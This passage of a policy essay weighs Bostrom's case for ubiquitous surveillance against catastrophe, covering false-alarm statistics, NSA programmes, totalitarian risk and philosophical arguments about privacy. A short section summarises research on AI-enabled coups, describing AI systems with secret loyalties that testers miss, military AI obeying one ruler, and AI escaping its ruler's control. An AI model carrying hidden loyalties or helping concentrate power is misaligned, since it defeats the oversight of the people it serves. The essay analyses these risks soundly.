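Only about one alarm in a thousand is correct. A person the detector flags is about a thousand times as likely to be a plotter as someone picked at random, but the chance for someone picked at random is only one in a million. If there were just 80 plotters, as Righetti's guess about the general public implies, the same detector would be correct in only about one alarm in 100,000.

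How many false alarms a society would accept depends partly on what the police do about them. Bostrom predicts, without endorsing the policy, that after easily made bombs had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 7,920 plotters, that would mean at most 792,000 innocent prisoners, so the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent.

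| False-alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | about 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | about 100 |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | about 10 |

More mistakes would be tolerable if the response were milder. Bostrom suggests in a note that the authorities might only bar people they weakly suspect from getting the equipment and materials needed for an attack. That would wrong each of them much less than prison would, but it would be useless against a weapon made from things people already have at home.

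These figures are for a single screening, but a freedom tag would screen its wearer continuously. If the 0.1 per cent rate applied every day, and errors were independent from one day to the next, the system would raise 8 million false alarms a day. Within a year it would flag about 31 per cent of innocent people at least once. To keep the year's total to 792,000, it could raise no more than one false alarm per 3.7 million person-days of monitoring.

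Repeated checks also help to catch plotters. A detector with a 10 per cent chance of detecting a plotter on any one day would catch about 96 per cent of plotters who prepare for 30 days.

In practice, daily screening would tend to repeat its errors about the same people. It would flag a chemistry teacher every working day and keep missing a plotter whose work resembles a hobby. It would therefore flag fewer new innocent people than the calculation suggests, but it would also catch fewer new plotters. The software could learn to ignore the teacher, but then it might also ignore a teacher who became dangerous.

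### Checking the alarms

Defenders of surveillance can reply that nobody need arrest people on the strength of one alarm, since in Bostrom's scheme an officer, and if necessary an inspector, would check it first. Suppose that the officer clears 99 per cent of the innocent people but also, by mistake, 5 per cent of the plotters, and that the inspector does equally well with those who remain:

| After review by | Plotters still suspected | Innocent people still suspected |
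|---|---|---|
| Software | 7,920 | 8 million |
| Officer | 7,524 | 80,000 |
| Inspector | 7,148 | 800 |

Nine in ten of the remaining suspects are now plotters. The staffing also looks manageable. Spending ten minutes on each of 8 million alarms a day would take about 260,000 officers worldwide, allowing for days off. That is less than three times the Stasi's full-time staff, for a population almost 500 times East Germany's.

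However, the extra checks raise the number of missed plotters from 80 with the software alone to about 850 with all three stages. If one attacker can kill billions, that increase outweighs the benefit of the checks.

The calculation also assumes that errors at each stage are independent. An officer who watches the same video as the software may well misjudge it in the same way. An inspector who opens the shed learns something new, so checking for physical signs of preparation should cut false alarms more than reviewing the same recording again.

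Investigators can also combine signs that are weak evidence on their own. If a sign is ten times as common among plotters as among other people, finding it multiplies the odds that someone is a plotter by ten. Four such signs, if unrelated, would raise the odds from one in a million to about one in a hundred, and six would make them roughly even.

But signs often occur together for innocent reasons. A farmer who buys fertilizer probably also has a barn and a truck, so all three together are hardly more suspicious than one. Judging suspicion also requires knowing how common each sign is among real plotters, and Binder's record contains only 28 biological attacks to study.

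### The dispute over data mining

American officials considered this kind of screening after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Jeff Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that it was the wrong tool for finding terrorists. They approved of tracing a known suspect's contacts, addresses and purchases, but objected to screening everyone for people who fit a statistical pattern.

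Retailers profit from using such patterns, even though doing so improves response rates to their mailings by only single-digit percentages. A letter sent to the wrong household costs little, but a mistaken terrorism investigation takes up agents' time and harms an innocent person.

Jonas and Harper's main example is the September 11 plot. Two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, were already suspects. Both got California driving licences under their real names, and the San Diego telephone directory listed al-Hazmi's address. In late August 2001 the FBI gave the search for al-Mihdhar to a single agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and had 30 days to open a case and try to find him. Jonas and Harper think a private investigator might easily have found both men in public records, though they admit they have the benefit of hindsight. The example is also limited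 to people already under suspicion, which Bostrom's lone attacker may not be.

The argument continued before the Senate Judiciary Committee in January 2007. Harper (2007) warned that predictive data mining would put law-abiding people under investigation for innocent behaviour. Taipale (2007), a specialist in technology policy, argued that predictive tools were needed and that good design and oversight could reconcile them with privacy. When the committee asked for evidence that data mining had stopped any attacks, Harper replied in writing that secrecy made it hard to know which programmes used data mining, let alone whether it worked.

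Language models have since weakened part of the case against screening. A message about killing thousands of people is much stronger evidence than a van rental, and software can now find one among billions. But someone who works alone may never write such a message. Language models also help investigators follow leads. An FBI agent with a modern model could have searched the public records for al-Mihdhar in minutes.

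### Bulk telephone records

The best-documented test of mass collection is a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed in 2013. The agency collected nearly all the call records of certain American telephone companies and kept them for five years. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what was said. Analysts started from a number they had reason to link to terrorism, then looked at its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one search would cover about a million numbers.

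The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, examined the results with access to classified files. PCLOB (2014) concluded that the programme had "shown minimal value in safeguarding the nation from terrorism". The intelligence agencies had compiled a list of 54 cases in which surveillance contributed to a success, and 12 of them involved the telephone records. The board sorted the 12 by what the records had done, counting some cases more than once:

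- In seven, the records added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots, nearly always repeating what the FBI had learned by other means.
- In five, they indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no American connection.
- In four, they gave the FBI telephone numbers quickly in an urgent investigation, but did not help to stop an attack.
- In one, they arguably identified an unknown suspect, who had sent money to a foreign terrorist group but was not planning an attack.
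- In none did they directly help to discover or disrupt a plot.

The board accepted that intelligence can be useful even if it doesn't stop an attack by itself, and that ruling out false leads saves effort. But it saw little evidence that the agencies would have learned less by requesting particular suspects' records.

Officials had often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway as a success for the NSA's programmes. The agency found the plotter, Najibullah Zazi, by monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, whom Zazi emailed for advice on mixing explosives. The NSA alerted the FBI, which identified Zazi and began watching his home near Denver. The bulk records contributed only some corroborating information about an accomplice the FBI already knew about.

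More than 100 agents from the FBI's Denver office alone worked on this one good lead. At that rate, 7,920 true alarms would occupy almost 800,000 agents before anyone looked into the false ones. Zazi also found out that the police were watching him, because they searched his car and an associate tipped him off. He did not go through with the attack, but a plotter with a finished weapon might respond by using it early.

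The telephone programme is good evidence that collecting everybody's records adds little when investigators begin with a suspect. It is weaker evidence about the freedom tag, because the NSA had no recordings of the calls and did not screen the whole population for suspicious behaviour.

### Targeted collection

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has a better record. It lets agencies collect the messages of selected foreigners abroad, and in 2025 they had about 350,000 targets, roughly one person in 23,000 worldwide. According to Lawfare, all five members of the oversight board agreed in 2023 that the intelligence was valuable and that Congress should renew the law, though they split over how to reform it.

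PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) credits the programme with helping to stop an attack on a concert in Europe. In another case, from 2023, the FBI identified an American who had picked out infrastructure sites to attack, and disrupted the possibly imminent attack less than a month later. Agents repeatedly searched the collected messages for him as he moved between communications platforms. This second case gives some support to adding up signals in stages, although the agents were following one suspect, not screening a population.

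The 2026 report is weaker evidence than the board's earlier findings because staff wrote it without a vote by a full board and took many of its examples from accounts that the intelligence agencies supplied. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) covers the doubts about a watchdog with only one member left. But the unanimous verdict of 2023 does not depend on the 2026 report.

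Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that collection may continue for up to a year under a court authorization reportedly granted in March. In November, Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) described an attempt to revive the law through the annual defence bill.

The NSA found Zazi through targeted collection because he wrote to somebody it was already monitoring. A person who plans alone and contacts nobody may give investigators no such lead. Screening everyone might find that person, but neither American programme tested this.

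Mass screening can keep false alarms very low when the police already know whom they are looking for. London's live face recognition gave about one false alert for every 300,000 faces, roughly a thirtieth of the 0.01 per cent rate that Bostrom's ratio requires. Detecting a plot by unknown people is harder. To test a system on that task, an agency could pay volunteers to act out harmless versions of a plot and check whether the system detected them. The test would measure only how well the system detects plots its designers had thought of.

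### Who would escape?

Some people can do dangerous work in plain view because it is their job. In autumn 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked for years on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences later found that the science alone could not prove where the spores came from.

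If the FBI was right that an anthrax researcher mailed the letters, a freedom tag would have shown him handling anthrax, which was part of his job. Investigators later pointed to the unusual hours he had spent in the laboratory at night before the mailings. A colleague would have been better placed to question those hours than a distant officer who knew nothing about the work.

American laboratories now vet the staff who handle dangerous pathogens. Bostrom objects that other countries may have laxer rules, and that the checks focus on samples of microbes when knowledge and technology increasingly matter more. Insiders are more capable than most attackers, so a surveillance system that missed only 1 per cent of plotters could still miss much of the danger if that 1 per cent worked in laboratories.

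Governments can hide whole weapons programmes. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. It then built up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organization that employed tens of thousands of people and secretly developed these weapons. Western governments learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

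The Soviet Union watched its citizens closely, and its secret police helped protect the programme. With freedom tags, the same government could more easily have caught someone like Pasechnik before he told anyone. Bostrom's answer is global governance with intrusive inspections, but the inspectors would need the recordings a guilty state would most want to withhold.

The people who run the surveillance are hard to watch too. The NSA monitored communications around the world but did not stop Snowden, its own contractor, from taking its secrets. The FBI's improper searches of Section 702 data in connection with civil unrest "numbered in the tens of thousands" between November 2020 and December 2021, according to extracts that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, published from the board's 2023 report.

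Closer supervision has helped. After Congress and the FBI tightened the rules, the bureau's searches for Americans fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. In the first months under the 2024 law, 98.5 per cent of searches followed the procedures. But PCLOB also warns that paperwork and fear of punishment may discourage agents from making searches that would reveal a real threat. Stricter control of the officers can therefore mean they catch fewer plotters.

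If one person in a million is a plotter, the chance that 260,000 randomly chosen officers include one is less than one in four. But plotters would have good reason to apply for the job, because an officer could dismiss the alarms that an accomplice set off. Whoever controlled the software that watches the officers could also exempt anyone they chose.

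## Could ubiquitous surveillance be a greater danger than the threats it prevents?

A system able to find one plotter in a million could also find anyone who planned to overthrow, vote out or criticise the people running it. The worst outcome would be stable totalitarianism, in which a regime controls nearly every part of life and lasts indefinitely because it can prevent rebellion, succession crises and outside competition.

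For Bostrom, an existential catastrophe is either the extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent blighting of our future potential for realizing value". A permanent tyranny fits the second description even if it kills nobody. Humanity might otherwise have had thousands or millions of years to find better ways to live, and a regime that never ended would take away that chance much as extinction would. But the regime has to be permanent, or nearly so. The Third Reich murdered millions of people, but it was not an existential catastrophe in this sense because it lasted only twelve years.

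### Why past totalitarian regimes ended

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes were short-lived largely by accident rather than by nature. He raised the question in a 2005 post for Econlib and answered it more fully in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Ćirković. Hitler had no serious opponents at home once he was dictator, and would probably have ruled for life if he had started fewer wars. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, but their successors relaxed the system. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping reintroduced markets, and Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms.

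Caplan thinks communist leaders lost faith mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. He rejects the popular explanation that communism collapsed because it did not work, since both regimes were very secure while they were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. A regime can shut out the rest of the world, but it then stops learning from other countries and eventually becomes too weak to resist them. North Korea shows how long this can take. Its regime has lasted since 1948 beside a far richer South Korea, through a famine and two father-to-son successions.

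Surveillance would help most against rebellion, because rebels have to find one another before they can act. It would not have to be very accurate. Police looking for people with doomsday weapons must find almost all of them, whereas Caplan concludes from the later Soviet Union that a government can keep a nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Mistaken arrests may even add to the fear. Sania and colleagues similarly found that the features of AI systems that enable authoritarian practices do not necessarily require advanced or accurate technology. Freedom tags could therefore help a dictator suppress dissent even if they failed to stop terrorists.

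Caplan doubted in 2008 that better surveillance would make totalitarian regimes last longer, because the people who end them are officials who hide their doubts. East Germany is good evidence for his view. The Stasi watched the population more closely than almost any other police force in history, yet the regime fell within weeks in autumn 1989, after Moscow declined to send troops and Leipzig's authorities decided not to use force against a huge demonstration.

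But the Stasi could not listen to everyone, and a freedom tag would cover officials too. By Gorbachev's own account, he told his wife on the night before he became Soviet leader that the country could not go on living as it did. They were walking in the garden because they avoided serious conversations indoors for fear of microphones, but a tag around his neck would have recorded him there too. A sceptic would be safe only by confiding in nobody, and perhaps not even then if lie detection becomes reliable.

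Surveillance helps less with succession. It can help a ruler choose a loyal heir, but the ruler still ages and the heir may change their mind. Caplan suggested that a future regime might use brain scans or genetic tests to keep sceptics out of the party, or extend the leader's life so that succession was rarely necessary.

### Supporters who never change sides

Work from 2025 and 2026 adds AI to this list. "Value lock-in" means that one group fixes its values so firmly that later generations cannot change them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a regime can never be sure of its human supporters but could far more easily guarantee the permanent loyalty of AI ones. Such a regime might also use technology to shape what people want and what their children believe.

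In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill expects events this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, about how well the long-run future goes, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists some of these causes, including institutions enforced by advanced AI, a global concentration of power and the first immortal people. His estimate is not a forecast of tyranny, because some of these causes could preserve good institutions as well as bad ones.

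AI could also make it easier to seize power in the first place. A coup normally needs soldiers and officials who will cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners tried to remove Gorbachev, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed in three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), worry that AI could replace the people who might refuse. A head of state could deploy military AI systems that obey only him, a developer could build in a secret loyalty that testers fail to detect, or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. A worldwide surveillance system would then be very valuable to plotters, who could use it to see at once who was organising against them.

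Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, share the concern. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They write that the existing checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else, and that a ruler could need fewer people's cooperation if the main functions of a state were automated. But they add that the checks may survive if the technology spreads quickly to many states and companies, and that AI may surpass people in a few fields long before it does so in general, which would leave time to respond.

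By contrast, *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long term, because autonomous systems will develop in ways that no ruler can predict or punish, and because automation will leave many citizens redundant and resentful. Unreliable AI is a real obstacle for a would-be dictator, since developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will follow instructions. But an AI system that escaped its ruler's control would not necessarily return power to the public. Resentful citizens threaten a ruler only if they can organise, which surveillance would make difficult.

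### One government and nowhere to flee

Surveillance inside one country leaves foreign competition in place. Only a world government, or a few equally repressive states like those in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would end that competition. A world government's officials would have no direct evidence that people could live better, and the government could stagnate for centuries without a rival overtaking it. A banned novelist would have no foreign publisher, and someone like Pasechnik, who defected to Britain, would have nowhere to go. Bostrom himself warns that such a world order has a "single point of failure", since whoever captured it might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way. He thinks a vulnerable world needs both pervasive policing and strong global governance, which is close to the combination Caplan fears most.

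Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government emerges in the next thousand years, and then lasts for at least a thousand, at 5 per cent. He also gives figures for particular circumstances:

| If this happens in the next thousand years | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
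| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

He calls the numbers guesswork, but offers them because they make disagreements clearer. If the risk is 25 per cent under a single world state and at least 0.1 per cent under every other arrangement, an overall risk of 5 per cent implies at most about a one-in-five chance that the world unites, though he does not say so. If it did unite, he expected this to happen gradually and peacefully, as in the European Union. Britain has since left the EU, which is a small reason to lower the figure.

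*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Caplan has his own estimate, but he told Econlib readers in 2008 that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. His warning is for people who want the world to unite against other dangers, because unification may be the greater danger.

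Bostrom suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, and that the danger is what it might become once no free country remained outside it. Bostrom could also point out that his argument requires only a body able to settle the gravest disputes between states, which would not need to run schools or set taxes. In theory, such a body would be much less dangerous. But a body that can make every state watch its citizens must be stronger than any state, and whoever captured it could try to extend its powers.

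### Would such a state even reduce catastrophes?

Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk. He sets aside the value of liberty for its own sake and counts only catastrophes, so it is no answer to him that survival matters more than freedom. He starts from instrumental convergence, the idea in AI safety that agents with very different goals would all seek power because power helps with almost any goal. A state that had to prevent disasters for centuries would first have to make sure it stayed in charge.

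He expects it to do this in several harmful ways. It would crush dissent, and he guesses that at least 15 per cent of people would strongly resist it, the same share Bostrom uses as his threshold for devastation. It would hold back new industries because they create new centres of power, as merchants once did among feudal landowners. It would keep nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself and look for more technologies like them. A religious, ethnic or commercial faction might also take it over and use it for narrower ends.

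The mass killing is the weakest part of this argument. If a regime can control a country by jailing a few thousand people a year, it has little reason to execute a billion. One commenter on the essay added that a state with very powerful AI would not need to kill dissenters, since they could not threaten it. That is probably right, but it also means that nobody could remove such a state. Tabarrok's point about stagnation is stronger, and Caplan arrives at it independently, since "avoid all change" is easier for officials to follow than a rule that requires them to judge which changes are safe.

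When commenters accused Tabarrok of misreading Bostrom, he conceded that some of his wording was sloppy but said he was disputing the conditional claim. Their objection does not answer his main argument, which is about how such a state would behave, no matter who proposed it.

### Can a careful system prevent a worse one?

Bostrom hopes that a careful surveillance system built in calm times would pre-empt a cruder one built in a crisis. This assumes that measures adopted in a panic are dangerous and hard to undo, and that a careful system would make them unnecessary.

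History gives a good deal of support to the first assumption. Emergency powers have often outlasted the emergency:

- Northern Ireland's Special Powers Act of 1922 was meant to last a year. The government renewed it repeatedly, made it permanent in 1933 and kept it for another forty years.
- The British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974. Versions of it stayed in force until a permanent law replaced them after 2000.
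- Syria kept its 1963 state of emergency until 2011. Egypt kept the one it declared after the assassination of President Sadat in 1981 until 2012.
- France ended the state of emergency that followed the Paris attacks of 2015 after two years, but first wrote several of its powers into ordinary law.

These are famous cases, so they cannot show how often it happens. Some emergencies do end. Britain abolished its wartime identity cards in 1952. In India, Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties in 1975, called an election in 1977 and lost it. Many historians think she expected to win, partly because censorship had hidden how unpopular she was. A government that could read everyone's messages would be less likely to misjudge its popularity.

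The idea that a careful system makes a panicked one unnecessary has less support. In 1978, after investigations into illegal spying, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required the government to get a special court's approval for wiretaps in national security cases. This was much like the measured scheme Bostrom has in mind. In October 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect communications without going to that court, and the NSA began collecting telephone records in bulk under the same programme. The law did have some effect in 2004, when senior officials threatened to resign over the programme's legality and forced changes to it.

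Powers prepared in advance can also speed up a takeover. The German constitution of 1919 let the president suspend civil rights in an emergency and let parliament cancel the order. On 28 February 1933, the day after the Reichstag fire, President Hindenburg used this power at Hitler's request to suspend freedom of speech and assembly and the privacy of letters and telephone calls. Parliament never cancelled the decree, which lasted until 1945.

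If an attack succeeded despite the careful surveillance system Bostrom proposes, the public would probably demand that the government remove the system's safeguards. The system can therefore pre-empt a panic only by preventing the attacks that would cause one.

### Weighing the two risks

On these considerations alone, ubiquitous surveillance is worth having if:

fall in catastrophe risk × loss from a catastrophe > rise in totalitarian risk × loss from totalitarianism

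The inputs below are illustrative. Losses are on a scale where 100 means humanity permanently loses its future. A catastrophe counts as 30 on average, because civilization would probably recover from many events that meet Bostrom's threshold. The 2 per cent in the right-hand column is the risk left over in the earlier example, where partial measures contained four out of five dangerous weapons. The rise of 2 percentage points comes from Caplan, whose estimate over a thousand years rises from 5 to 25 per cent if the world unites, or about 2 points a century.

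| | Severe threat, well-guarded system | Milder threat, poorly guarded system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe this century without surveillance | 10% | 2% |
| Share of that risk that surveillance removes | 60% | 50% |
| Fall in catastrophe risk | 6 points | 1 point |
| Loss from a catastrophe | 30 | 30 |
| **Expected benefit** | **1.8** | **0.3** |
| Rise in the risk of permanent totalitarianism | 0.5 points | 2 points |
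| Loss from permanent totalitarianism | 100 | 100 |
| **Expected cost** | **0.5** | **2.0** |

With the left-hand inputs, surveillance prevents more than three times as much harm as it causes. With the right-hand inputs, it causes nearly seven times as much harm as it prevents, and it would still do more harm than good if every catastrophe meant extinction, since the benefit would then be only 1.0. Nobody has evidence good enough to rule out either column. Caplan accepts the logic of the left-hand column, writing that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is really doomed without decisive action, but he thinks people usually overestimate how doomed they are.

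The comparison can also include Bostrom's point about pre-emption. Suppose that any catastrophe would lead the survivors to build a crude surveillance system, with a one-in-five chance of permanent tyranny. In the severe case, this adds 2 points of totalitarian risk if nobody builds the careful system beforehand. The careful system would remove 60 per cent of that, or 1.2 points, which is more than the 0.5 points it adds. In the milder case, it would remove only 0.2 points and add 2. Bostrom's point therefore strengthens the case for surveillance most where that case was already strong.

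The two sides of the inequality are not fully independent. If surveillance radicalises people, as Ćirković fears, its benefit falls while its harm remains. A world government might also prevent great wars, which would add to the benefit.

### Which disaster could people recover from?

The answer depends heavily on the figures for loss, which depend on whether people could recover. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, more than twice the share in Bostrom's threshold, and Europe recovered within a few centuries. A modern economy might be more fragile, since it relies on specialists and long supply chains, but unless a plague killed everyone, survivors would still have books, tools and the freedom to rebuild.

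Most totalitarian regimes have fallen or softened within a lifetime, and the claim that a future one would last for ever depends on technologies that do not yet exist in reliable form. Caplan's 5 per cent estimate also includes regimes that last a thousand years and then end, which would be terrible but might leave most of humanity's future intact. If the average loss from the regimes in the right-hand column were below 15 instead of 100, surveillance would be worth having there too.

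Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would use different figures again. Whether a loss is permanent would matter much less to them, and many people would rather live under a dictatorship than die in an epidemic. Someone with this view could easily consider a catastrophe the greater loss.

A commenter on Tabarrok's essay proposed limiting the danger by allowing unusually strong surveillance only during a period of unusually high risk and only for certain activities. Tabarrok answered that this works only if people have a reliable way to take the powers back, and the record of emergency laws is not encouraging. The period might also never end, because the surveillance would have to stay if nobody found an adequate defence against some weapon.

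## What may a liberal state demand in privacy for protection from catastrophe?

People would lose privacy under ubiquitous surveillance even if their government never became a tyranny, because officials could look into anyone's home. Whether a liberal state may demand this depends partly on what governments are for.

### Protection as the purpose of the state

Thomas Hobbes made security the reason for having a government. *Leviathan* (1651) argues that people without a common power over them live in fear of violent death, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others. They therefore agree to obey a sovereign, who may decide which actions and opinions threaten the peace. An easily made bomb would make Hobbes's description more accurate, since the weakest person could then destroy a city. But Hobbes's subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign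 can protect them, so a surveillance state that failed to stop attacks would lose its claim to their obedience.

John Locke thought that people form governments for protection, but that it was foolish to seek it from a ruler with unlimited power. In the *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), he compares this to avoiding polecats and foxes while thinking it safe "to be devoured by lions". The comparison assumes that a ruler can do far more harm than any private person. With a Type-1 vulnerability, a private person could kill as many people as a ruler could, so Locke's conclusion would need a further argument.

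John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* (1859) that a government may use force against people only to prevent harm to others. This allows some preventive policing, although Mill warned that governments abuse the power to prevent crimes far more easily than the power to punish them. He would not ban poisons, which have lawful uses, but would have sellers record each buyer's name and address, the quantity, and the stated purpose. Such a register covers people only when they buy something dangerous, so, like other controls on materials, it would not stop someone from making an easy bomb out of ordinary materials.

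### Is there a moral right to privacy?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu go much further than Mill. They argue that liberal democracies may have to give up much privacy to stop terrorists who have weapons of mass destruction, and that doing so would violate no moral right. According to Sotala's *Book review* (2012), the core thesis of their book *Unfit for the Future* is that human morality evolved for cooperation in small groups and copes badly with such weapons and with climate change. Their best-known remedy is to improve people's moral dispositions, if necessary by biological means.

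In *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu define the right to privacy narrowly, as a right that other people not acquire true beliefs about you. Even without such a right, it would still be wrong to break into a house to learn its owner's secrets, or to use them for blackmail. Persson and Savulescu imagine an all-knowing and morally perfect God who would know everybody's secrets without wronging anyone, and they conclude that knowing is not itself a wrong.

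The critic Jan Christoph Bublitz raised the case of stalking. The reply is that nobody has a right not to be looked at for a moment, and the passage of time alone cannot create one. A state may still outlaw stalking, because someone who takes the trouble to follow a person for weeks probably plans to use what they learn.

Both examples support limits on government. God is harmless in the first because he is morally perfect, which no government is. And a government that records everybody openly plans to use the recordings, so the reasoning about stalkers applies to it too. Persson and Savulescu accept that the common good can justify legal rights to privacy. If they are right that watching is not wrong in itself, people can still object to what the watchers might do. Many would reject that premise, since they would mind a neighbour who could see through their walls, however kind and discreet.

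### Whose liberty, for whose safety?

After September 2001, politicians often spoke of finding a new balance between liberty and security. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected to this image in a 2003 article, "Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance". He argued that a right should not shrink whenever respecting it becomes more burdensome. Cutting people's liberty also gives the government more power, which is itself a danger to them, and the cut may only make people feel that something is being done. His best-known objection is that the loss of liberty in practice falls mainly on a minority who resemble the suspects, even though talk of balance suggests that "we" all give up some liberty for our safety.

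In Britain, for example, a 2001 law let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial if it could not deport them, while British suspects stayed free. In December 2004 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against these detentions by eight votes to one. It reasoned that if the government could manage the danger from British suspects without locking them up, it could hardly claim that it needed to lock up the foreigners.

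A universal freedom tag does better on Waldron's test because ministers would wear it too and voters would have a personal reason to oppose abuse. Bostrom's cheaper version, with tags only for "individuals of heightened concern", is the kind of bargain Waldron warned about. Even with universal tags, suspicion would fall unevenly if the software made more mistakes about some groups than others.

The image of balance is hard to avoid altogether. Benjamin Wittes observes in *Against A Crude Balance* that even people who try to reject it end up using it. The criminologist Lucia Zedner calls the metaphor perilous but too pervasive to ignore, and in *Securing liberty in the face of terror* (2005) she asks what is being weighed, what tips the scales, and in whose interest.

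Waldron takes security seriously too. In *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)* (2009), he considers whether people need it before they can enjoy any rights. But he complains in *Safety and security* that writers define liberty with care and almost never say what they mean by security. Surveillance might provide security if the word means only a lower chance of being killed. If it also means being able to live without fear, someone afraid of the officer watching him has lost some security as well as some liberty.

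### Power that nobody uses

Republican political philosophers, who take their name from ancient Rome, have a different objection. They think a person is free only if nobody has unchecked power over them. Their standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master may never give an order, but he could, so the slave has to stay in his favour. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) restates the view that any such domination reduces a person's freedom, however much latitude the master allows.

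On this view, an official who can open anyone's recordings at will dominates even people whose recordings he has never opened. So Bostrom's standby system would reduce liberty as soon as it was installed, even if nobody ever switched it on.

Republican theorists accept some surveillance, because they think power stops being domination when the people subject to it can control it through law and politics. But people cannot challenge a search they never hear about. Hoye and Monaghan argue in *Surveillance, freedom and the republic* that the traditional republican checks are no longer enough to control surveillance. They propose stronger privacy and a new institution dedicated to countering surveillance.

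The argument can also support surveillance. If other people's unchecked power makes someone unfree, then everyone is unfree in a world of easily made bombs, because everyone is at the mercy of billions of others. Republicans have always wanted the state to protect people from private masters as well as officials, so they would have a strong reason to want those bombs policed, but they would insist that citizens control the police.

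Niko Kolodny, in *The Pecking Order* (2023), doubts that domination is the right worry, because any group strong enough to restrain a would-be master could also become one. He thinks people object instead to being made someone's inferior. That view would favour Bostrom's panel of 100 randomly chosen citizens over a permanent corps of freedom officers, since the panel's members would go back to being watched like everyone else.

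### Rights that yield to large stakes

Few philosophers think that every right holds whatever the consequences. Robert Nozick, who defended rights more firmly than most, left open in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether a government might violate them to avert "catastrophic moral horror". In 1989 Michael Moore defended "threshold deontology", the view that people must respect a right until doing so causes enough harm, and beyond that point should act according to the consequences. The threshold is presumably lower for violating privacy than for torture. Bostrom relied on a similar idea when he set his threshold for devastation below extinction.

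Larry Alexander objected in 2000 that any threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, a government must respect the right when 999 people are in danger but may violate it when one more person is. Defenders of thresholds can answer that morality has many vague boundaries and that laws often draw sharp ones, such as a voting age.

Probability is a harder problem for surveillance. The usual examples involve a bomb that will certainly go off, but nobody knows whether anyone will invent a black ball. One response is to multiply the harm by its probability. A 2 per cent chance of 1.2 billion deaths amounts to 24 million expected deaths, which would pass almost any threshold. But this method also gives great weight to far-fetched dangers. A one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and almost anybody can invent a scenario that is hard to rate as less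 likely than that.

Bostrom himself described an extreme form of this problem in "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), in which an unarmed mugger talks Pascal out of his wallet by promising an enormous reward. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the reward is so large that its expected value still exceeds the value of the wallet's contents.

Governments have reasoned in a similar way. The journalist Ron Suskind reported in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the US government to respond to even a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. That exaggerates the expected harm a hundredfold. Applied consistently, the rule would also treat a 1 per cent chance that the response causes a disaster as a certainty.

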